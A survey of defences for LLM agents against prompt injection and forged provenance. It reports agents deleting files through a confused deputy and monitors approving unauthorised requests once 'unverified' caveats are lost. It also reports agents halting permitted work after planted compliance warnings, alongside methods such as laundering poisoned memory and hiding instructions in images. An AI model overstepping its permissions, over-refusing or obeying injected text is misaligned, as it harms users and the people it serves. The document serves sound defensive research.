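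Correctness tests are still worth running. In one type of attack, the token allowed deletions in a temporary folder that contained a link to a place outside it. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34 attempts to delete through the link, but the monitor followed the link first and denied them all. In separate tests, Leong found a bug in the age check, which accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because its age came out negative.

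The 31 deletions show a different limit: the token specified which files the agent could delete, but not whether anyone wanted them deleted. In these trials, a legitimate tool signed content that an attacker had written, which made the tool a confused deputy. The signature was genuine, the token was valid and the files were in the permitted folder, so the monitor allowed the deletions.

The exact rate matters less than whether it can happen at all, since the test used only a few versions of the attack and the result depended on the response limit. When Leong let the models write longer answers, the count rose to 36 of 42. Honest deletions also rose, from 120 to 144 of 150, because the original limit had cut off many of Claude's responses.

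A narrower permission would have stopped many of these deletions. In the invoice agent's case, a token limited to one invoice, one amount and one confirmed account would block the £48,000 request, whereas a token to pay suppliers would let it through if the thief's account counted as a supplier's.

The monitor also has to cover every route into the prompt, because signing memory records doesn't stop a forged tool result. In a simulation with 37 models, Leong replaced unsigned text from several routes with a notice that verification had failed, and average attack success fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. No attack through a forged memory or tool result succeeded. The remaining successes were deletions by models that acted on the rest of the conversation, such as a routine request to go ahead with maintenance.

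### Keeping a note's origin when the agent rewrites it

A signature on a note identifies whoever signed it, which may be the agent itself. Louck gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a note summarizing it in its own words. Weeks later the agent reads the note as its own memory and acts on it. The record that the content came from a web page has been lost, although nobody altered the note after the agent wrote it.

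An untrusted claim can also gain authority when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several planted notes seem to agree. Louck's monitor records each item's source when the item is written, based on the channel it arrived on. Anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. Such an item can be used for a payment only if two independent trusted sources, such as the supplier registry and the bank, confirm the relevant value, or if the user approves that exact payment. Two copies of a web page do not count as independent sources.

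Louck compared this design with four alternatives on eight models. The attacks were meant to trigger an action such as a payment, either directly or after laundering the source in one of these three ways.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking which items a note came from | 0% | 47% |
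| Source tracking that assumes memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row is modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, neither of which is designed to repair a memory that an attacker has already poisoned. Louck's own zeros are again close to a correctness test, because the attacker could not falsify the origin label. The design requires two sources instead of one because output from a compromised trusted channel still gets a trusted label.

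For comparison, Louck also tested content scoring, using a model to score each note for maliciousness and varying the score at which notes were blocked. At the strictest setting that still let every honest action through, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded. The only setting that stopped all the attacks also stopped every honest action. After laundering, malicious and honest notes looked too similar for any setting to separate them.

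When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources vouch for a value, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 96% to 77%. Karunanidhi's memory system had the same problem when it excluded untrusted notes.

*PerMIT* (2026) also labels memories by source, and a note that the agent wrote does not count as evidence for anything. Its software shows the user every value that would be used in a batch of actions, rather than trying to follow the model's internal reasoning. The user's approval applies to the values on the screen, which avoids the misleading approval prompts that Choi and colleagues found in coding agents.

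### How "unverified" turns into "authorised"

A warning that a claim is unverified can also disappear without an attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied teams in which one agent proposes an action, others summarise and store the proposal, and a monitor approves or refuses it. These monitors are language models, unlike the software monitors described above. The claim that an action is authorised may remain through each step while the warning gets lost.

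Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Hu tested each monitor on four versions of every request: one with no claim of authorisation, one with a claim marked as unverified, one with the same claim unmarked, and one with a claim marked as verified. The table shows average approval for six of the eleven monitors.

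| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Marking removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Without the marking, most of these monitors treated a bare claim much like a verified one. Mistral-7B approved everything that came with a claim, so removing the marking could not raise its approval rate. Hu removed the whole phrase, which also named the agent making the claim, so the difference can't be attributed to one word alone.

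Naming the source worked much less well than warning that the claim was unverified. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the requests when Hu marked the claim only as reported by the requester, but 16% in the same test when the claim carried the word "unverified". A label that correctly names who made a claim can still lead a monitor to treat the claim as verified.

Hu then looked at how often ordinary processing removes the warning. Summarising models lost it completely in 10–13% of 60 outputs, while models that compressed text for memory lost it in 36–90% of their notes. In a full chain of summariser, memory and monitor, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky requests, up from 0–5%.

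The warning also led the monitors to refuse safe requests. They refused between 47% and 100% of 16 safe requests while it was visible, and none after the chain. The marking seems to have made the monitors more cautious about everything, without helping them tell good requests from bad ones.

Hu tried several repairs in the text itself:

- Adding the warning back at the end of notes that had lost it lowered risky approval by 15 to 27 percentage points. It stayed far above its original level.
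- A better summariser kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but risky approval was still 43% to 48%. The summary often stated the authorisation first and put the caveat at the end.
- An instruction to accept only verified authorisation worked for two of the Qwen monitors. It made a smaller one more vulnerable and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests.

Putting the status in a structured data field was no more reliable. Qwen2.5-7B kept the warning in 85% to 88% of summaries when it arrived as a field, but in only 20% to 25% when it arrived as prose. Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 10% of summaries when it arrived as a field and in 100% when it arrived as prose. A field helps little if a model can rewrite it. Hu recommends carrying the status separately from the text, so that the monitor can read it directly, but did not build such a system. The open-weight monitors in the main test had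 at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may be better at taking caveats into account.

### Signing a label when a tool decodes hidden text

Yocam and colleagues built a system in which the agents do not control the label. Their attack hides an instruction in a company logo in an email signature, where a text filter cannot detect it because the logo is an image. Later a tool extracts the text, and one agent passes it to the next as an ordinary tool result.

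The defence acts when the tool returns the extracted text. Software in the layer between agents and tools gives the text a label according to one rule:

label = untrusted, if the tool decodes hidden content or if any of its inputs is untrusted

The software signs the label together with the text, the tool's name and a list of the inputs. It keeps the signed record in its own ledger and gives the agents only a reference number. Before a sensitive tool runs, the software looks up everything the call depends on. It also checks whether any untrusted decoded text has entered the agent's context, even if the agent didn't mention it.

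Without a defence, all 24 versions of the attack succeeded. A keyword scanner and a pattern-matching filter each let through 15 of them (62.5%), while the new system let through none. A simpler tracker with unsigned labels also let through none, so this test showed no benefit from signing them. To find out what each part of the new system contributed, the researchers removed the parts one at a time and tried three attacks.

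| Part removed | Original attack | Agent presents a valid label from unrelated data | Agent forges a label and sends it to another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Labelling at the decoding step | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signature | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Ledger | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Check before sensitive tools | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

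The signature proves that a label is genuine, which matters when the receiving system has no access to the ledger. But an agent can attack by presenting a genuine label from harmless data, and it would then have a valid signature, much as Leong's deputy did. The ledger shows whether the label is the right one for the action.

As long as messages between agents pass through the same software, this approach avoids the loss that Hu measured. The ledger still records where the text came from, however much a summariser rewords it. If an agent passes the content on by another route, the label is lost.

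However, the published labelling rule marks text as untrusted only if a listed decoding tool produced it or an untrusted input led to it. An ordinary email read through a normal mail tool would count as trusted. A company could add its mail tool to the list, but then every email would block later payments until someone cleared it. Text from a decoder missing from the list would also count as trusted, and an attack through such a decoder succeeded in the researchers' test.

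Some legitimate tasks need decoded text. One of the three tasks in the trial was to pay an invoice using a number read from a scan, and the system blocked it. All three tasks succeeded when an authorised person or policy could mark a particular value as trusted. But the system labels a tool's output as a whole, so marking a scan as trusted in order to use its invoice number would seem to mark everything else on the page as trusted too. The person who does this also has to know that the account number belongs to the supplier.

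### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

FIDES, a form of data-flow tracking, comes with Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft describes FIDES as experimental and offers it only in Python. FIDES gives each piece of content two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other as public, private or specific to a user. When pieces are combined, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind.

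In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report that contains a planted request to publish a secret file. FIDES treats the report as untrusted, and treats the agent's context as private once the agent opens the file. The tool for posting comments accepts only public material, so FIDES blocks the post or asks the user to approve it. Other tools, such as one that changes files, can be blocked whenever the context contains untrusted content.

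FIDES enforces the labels but doesn't verify them. The developer decides which tools return trusted data, and could write code that labels an email by its authenticated sender. By default, both the director's genuine email and the thief's would be untrusted. The invoice agent also needs a rule that two levels of trust can't express: an email may set the amount but not the account number.

When a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as untrusted but public. This default protects better against attacks than against leaks. If the unlabeled tool reads the payroll database, for example, the rule against publishing private data will not apply to what it returns.

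### Signed agent cards and payment mandates

Agents from different companies also need a way to identify one another. Under A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, each agent publishes a card listing its name, skills, address and login requirements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the specification makes signatures on these cards optional and recommends that clients verify any they find.

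According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, software checks the card by putting it into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and verifying the signature with a key that the signature itself identifies. As with DKIM, a dishonest company can pass by signing with its own key, so the check is useful only if the client already has a record of which keys belong to the company it is meant to deal with.

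Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, so public use of the standard address is still small. Two people reviewed the cards and classed one as malicious because its description tried to make other agents recommend it first. A signature would not have helped, since the company may well have written the description itself. The researchers also had nine language models judge 260 invented malicious cards, and individual models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of them. When software verifies the signature and a model judges the description, the reliability of the second check therefore depends heavily on the model.

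Payment protocols attach the user's permission to a particular purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes two of them, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol.

| Mechanism | What software can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES labels | The action follows the developer's rules for the labelled data | Whether the labels are right and the data is true |
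| Signed A2A card | The holder of a certain key signed this exact card | Whether the agent can do what the card claims |
| Credentials on an A2A request | The caller meets the receiving agent's login requirements | Why the caller's model made the request |
| Google's signed mandate | The user authorised these transaction details | Whether someone misled the user |
| Visa's protocol | The agent's identity, for the merchant | Whether the user wants this purchase |

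A mandate is closer to what the invoice agent needs than a general permission to pay suppliers. If the thief changes the account number after the director signs, the payment details no longer match the mandate. But the director may still sign for the wrong account if the agent shows them the thief's number before the signing.

*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes an identity card that would also state the most an agent may ever do. A central registry would sign the agent's identifier, public key and permission limit together. This would stop an agent with read-only access from making any payment, but it would not settle whether an agent that may pay suppliers should make a particular payment, because the limit doesn't describe the current task.

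A correct permission can still fail if the software checks it at the wrong moment. Suppose the invoice agent may spend £50,000 a day and submits two payments of £48,000 at almost the same time. If the software checks both before recording either, each appears to be within the limit. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money as part of the check and then issuing a single-use credential, so the second payment would fail.

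## False alarms and the choice of response

Most conflict signals have an innocent explanation, because honest inputs vastly outnumber hostile ones. Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are hostile. A check that flags 95% of the hostile inputs and 2% of the honest ones would flag 95 hostile inputs and 1,998 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
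| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged inputs, about 4.5%, are attacks. A flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 21.

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of flags that are attacks to only 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.7%.

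The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of inputs an agent reads during a task. If each honest input has an independent 2% chance of triggering one, a task with ten honest inputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured this effect for fifteen content filters on 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks. At its default setting, the PIGuard filter flagged 29.5% of the outputs, including a plain confirmation that a password had changed, and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Another filter, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of these outputs and only 0.7% of those from a second benchmark, so content filters don't necessarily produce many false alarms.

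### When a second check helps

Suppose a second check with the same error rates is run only on the flagged inputs, and its errors are independent of the first check's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 attacks and 40 of the 1,998 honest inputs. About 69% of these flags would be attacks, but the two checks together would miss ten attacks instead of five.

The improvement depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. If the first compares the sender's name with the staff directory and the second compares the job title with the same directory, an outdated entry for a new finance director will trigger both. If the second check always repeats the first one's verdict, the share of alarms that are real attacks stays at 4.5%. If it catches 90 attacks but also flags half of the first check's false alarms, the share rises to 8.3%. A company therefore needs to know how the second check performs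 on the first one's mistakes, because its error rate on ordinary mail doesn't measure this.

Comparing the bank account with the supplier record would be a better second check, because an outdated staff directory wouldn't affect it. But a merger could change a supplier's staff and its bank account in the same week.

Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a check for agents that choose between software packages. It flags a publisher's claims about a competitor's package, because a publisher is entitled to describe only its own. On 600 honest pairs of packages or shop listings, the check flagged 6 pairs with one language model reading the text and 4 with another, including 2 that were flagged with both. If the flags were independent, the average overlap would be 6 × 4 / 600 = 0.04 pairs. The counts are tiny,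 but they suggest that the two models often respond to the same features of the text.

### Matching the response to the action

Kariyappa and colleagues, who tested only removal, list several ways to respond to a flag. Confirmation through another channel is a further option.

| Response | Cost when the flag is false | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the flagged part | The agent loses information it may need | Text the task can do without, such as sales copy |
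| Annotate it | The model may ignore the note, or distrust honest text | Summaries and other reading that leads to no action |
| Block the input or action | The task stops | Actions that break a firm rule, such as exceeding a permission |
| Ask the user | Time and attention | Actions the user can judge, such as whom to invite |
| Confirm through another channel | A phone call and some delay | Large payments, changed bank details, account recovery |

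Suppose calling the supplier on a stored number costs £20 in staff time and always exposes a fraud. A flagged request for £48,000 has a 4.5% chance of being hostile, so paying it without calling would lose about £2,180 on average, and the call is clearly worth making. Deleting every flagged email would be a poor policy, because the company would lose 21 honest messages for each hostile one.

The expected loss from an unflagged request is only about £2.50. But this assumes that 1 in 1,000 emails is fraudulent, which is the rate for the whole mailbox, and the rate is probably higher among emails that change a supplier's bank account. If 1 in 20 of those is fraudulent, the expected loss from an unflagged one is about £129, and the company should call about every such change, whether or not it is flagged.

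### What removal and annotation cost

Louck and colleagues compared several responses in an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 72 attacks in which one publisher made a false claim about a rival's package. They also measured how often each response changed the agent's choice between honest packages.

| Response | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
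| Name the publisher as the source of the text | 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warn that nobody has checked claims about rivals | 51 | 9.3% |
| Mark the sentence and tell the agent not to base its choice on it | 3 | 2.8% |
| Remove the sentence | 0 | 2.6% |
| Remove the whole description | 0 | 21.0% |

When the software named the publisher, the agent often repeated who had made the claim and then relied on it anyway. In the attacks that still succeeded with the stronger note, the agent took the note as the platform's own warning about the honest package.

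Removing one sentence did much less damage than removing the whole description, but it could still harm the publisher. When the software removed text from an honest entry, only 28% to 42% of the description remained. About half of the removed passages the researchers inspected were publishers' statements about their own packages, which the software should have left alone.

Those losses arose because the software removed any sentence it classified as a claim about a rival. When Louck and colleagues restricted removal to entries that the separate entitlement check had already flagged, the software changed none of 348 honest choices on another model and still stopped 130 of 131 attacks.

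A removed sentence may also be true and important, such as a warning that another package has a security flaw. The researchers suggest exempting recognised security teams, which would require the platform to decide who qualifies.

### What blocking and asking cost

Blocking does the most harm when the agent needs outside instructions to finish a task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks, each containing at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. A GPT-4o agent completed 53% of the tasks without a defence, 10% with PIGuard and none with a ProtectAI filter.

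Blocking can keep an agent from completing its task even when the alarm is correct. With Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the same agent completed 60% of tasks without an attack and 21% with one. The filter discarded the entire tool output along with the attack, so the agent lost information it needed.

Asking the user avoids that loss but takes time. At two minutes each, the 2,093 flags in the example would take about 70 hours to review. An independent second check would cut this to a little over four hours. Someone who has just dismissed twenty false alarms may also approve the next request without reading it. AgentDyn provides no evidence of how well people handle such questions. Agents that stopped to ask failed their tasks, so Li and colleagues told them to continue without confirmation.

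### Planted warnings that stop honest work

Attackers can exploit an agent that stops too easily when something looks wrong. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* tests false warnings that work is on hold for compliance reasons. The warnings were planted in documents and other text that an agent reads. No real hold existed, so the agent should have finished the task.

The tasks came from the AgentAbstain benchmark, and the planted warning reached the agent in 51 of the 63 selected tasks. Agents based on three models attempted each task with ordinary instructions and again with an extra instruction to stop at any sign of risk. The table shows how often an agent completed a task without the warning but failed it with the warning.

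| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the tasks that had no planted warning under either set of instructions, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the harm. GPT-5.4's completion rate on the same tasks fell from 88% to 71% when it was told to be cautious, so some of its failures were probably unrelated to the planted text.

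In the halted DeepSeek run mentioned earlier, the agent had noticed that the record listed the file as approved, with no restrictions, but it obeyed the planted warning. Finding the conflict didn't help, because the agent wrongly trusted the warning over the record.

Under the proposed remedy, Verify-Before-Abstain, the agent must not stop on an unverified source's word alone. It must first look for support in official records or in the material itself, and should still stop if the material is confidential. In the trial, each record also had a tag showing its source's trust level.

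On 15 document tasks with planted warnings, replacing the cautious instruction with the new rule raised DeepSeek's completion rate from 27% to 100%, GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73% and Gemini's from 13% to 100%. With ordinary instructions, DeepSeek completed 80% of these tasks, GPT-5.4 67% and Gemini 100%. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 did worse by two tasks with the rule than with ordinary instructions, and Gemini did worse by one. Much of the rule's benefit therefore seems to come from dropping the cautious instruction.

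The next table shows how often agents using the rule refused to act, depending on what the attacker could write. The first figure in each cell is for document tasks and the second for publishing tasks.

| What the attacker could write | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | 0% / 25% | 27% / 62% | 0% / 25% |
| The warning and its source tag | 0% / 19% | 20% / 50% | 7% / 38% |
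| These and the official approval record | 100% / 62% | 93% / 69% | 93% / 69% |

Forging the tag made little difference in most cases. In the runs the paper describes, the agents checked the warning against the official record. When the attacker also changed that record, refusing was the right decision on the available evidence. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the record, and the trial didn't test how a company would authenticate the tags.

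The rule can also make an agent too willing to act. On seven publishing tasks with data that really was confidential, GPT-5.4 disclosed some of the data in three tasks with the rule and in two without it, although the other two models disclosed data less often with the rule.

For the invoice agent, a warning that a supplier is under investigation is another claim to check. Briefly holding the payment, with a deadline for confirming the warning, would usually do less harm than obeying the warning or ignoring it.

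Attackers can exploit conflict signals in a similar way. If the company suspends a supplier after several failed checks, an attacker can get any supplier suspended by sending clumsy forgeries in its name. The company should hold the suspicious messages and leave the supplier's account alone.

### Detectors that learn the wrong cue

A detector trained on examples can produce false alarms because it has learned something other than what its designers intended. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied linear probes that detect injected text from a model's activations, without using provenance.

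Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case. AUROC doesn't account for how rare attacks are, so when they are rare, most alarms from a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can still be false. It also depends on which harmless cases researchers choose.

In the usual test, the harmless cases are other moments from the same attacked runs. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the wording or the model's activations.

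They then tried harder comparisons. One was a clean twin, which is the same moment in the same task without the injection. Another was a look-alike, which puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also used harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table shows the median share flagged across six open models at the default threshold. The first figure in each cell is for applications the probe saw in training, and the second is for new ones.

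| Harmless case | Standard probes | Probes also trained on twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% / 70% | 17% / 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% / 94% | 11% / 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% / 82% | 33% / 15% |

The extra training data made the probes miss more attacks written as plain text in new applications. The retrained probes flagged 58% of these attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

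Kale and Vishwanath estimated that if 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, standard probes in familiar applications would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a slower second check, and the retrained probes would send 74,000. Only 10,000 of the million would be attacks, so attacks could make up at most 3% of what the standard probes sent and 14% of what the retrained probes sent. At a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the standard probes flagged 22% of look-alikes and the retrained probes 2%.

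The position cue comes from AgentDojo, but other shortcuts are more widespread. A simple text classifier also learned to flag the attack's formatting. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that other defences rejected harmless inputs because of their position, particular words or topic. Ordinary code that compares an account number with a directory doesn't learn from examples, so it can't pick up such shortcuts. A provenance checker that asks a language model to judge the text, as PIPES does, could have similar biases.

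### Honest mismatches

A provenance checker can raise a false alarm when an honest message has the same mismatch as an attack. Examples include forwarded invoices, requests from someone covering for a colleague, and mail from a supplier that has changed its name. Published trials contain very few such cases.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) reports no false blocks in the largest trial, which ran a permission checker on 517,401 emails from the Enron company archive. But the paper calls the trial a "plumbing check", because the checker looks only at labels, permissions and destinations, and every honest message in the test went to a permitted destination.

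*SpanGuard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker that judges each passage by the user's request and by the tool and field that supplied it. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini completed 70.5% of AgentDojo's benign tasks with the checker and 73.7% without it. However, AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions from third parties.

AgentDyn is harder in that respect, and PIPES did well on it. But an instruction from the expected source, such as a verification code from GitHub's official address, isn't an honest mismatch. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes ten cases that mix emails from genuine suppliers with one from an impostor using a lookalike domain. The agent can consult a list of the correct addresses, so these cases don't test what happens when a genuine supplier changes its address. *KC-Bench*, where agents often missed false names, includes no honest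 customers whose names differ from the record.

The best evidence from real text comes from Louck and colleagues, whose check flagged 6 of 645 honest pairs of packages or shop listings (0.9%). They examined the five flags on packages. Three came from honest publishers who had mentioned another package, for example to describe their own as faster, and the other two were errors in matching names. None of the five affected the agent's choice.

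Three such publishers are too few to show how a check treats honest mismatches in general. The overall rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.9%. If that range applied to the mailbox in the earlier example, between 5% and 32% of flagged messages would be attacks.

A detector of hijacked business accounts offers a closer parallel to a changed name. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), the full system caught 33 of 50 hijacked accounts and raised 41 false alarms. In 32 of the 41, it had detected a change in a legitimate business's content, language or target country. An earlier version without the added knowledge raised 138 false alarms, 109 of them for such changes. The added knowledge removed most of these false alarms, but legitimate changes remained the main cause.

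An agent cannot verify some honest claims from the message alone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that rejects such claims will refuse genuine refunds, while one that accepts them will pay anyone who makes the claim. They argue informally that no fixed policy can avoid both errors.

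They assume the agent can't find out whether the approval is real. If the department head records approvals in the finance system, ordinary software can look this one up there. The dilemma remains for approvals given by phone or in a corridor, and a company can make it less common by recording more of these approvals.

A better trial would pair each attack with an honest message that has the same mismatch, and report false alarms on those honest messages separately, because an average over all honest mail can hide a serious failure. If 1% of honest messages come from people covering for a colleague, and a check flags all of those and no others, its overall false-alarm rate is only 1%. If a check flagged none of 300 honest messages with a mismatch, its false-alarm rate on messages of that kind would probably be below 1%.
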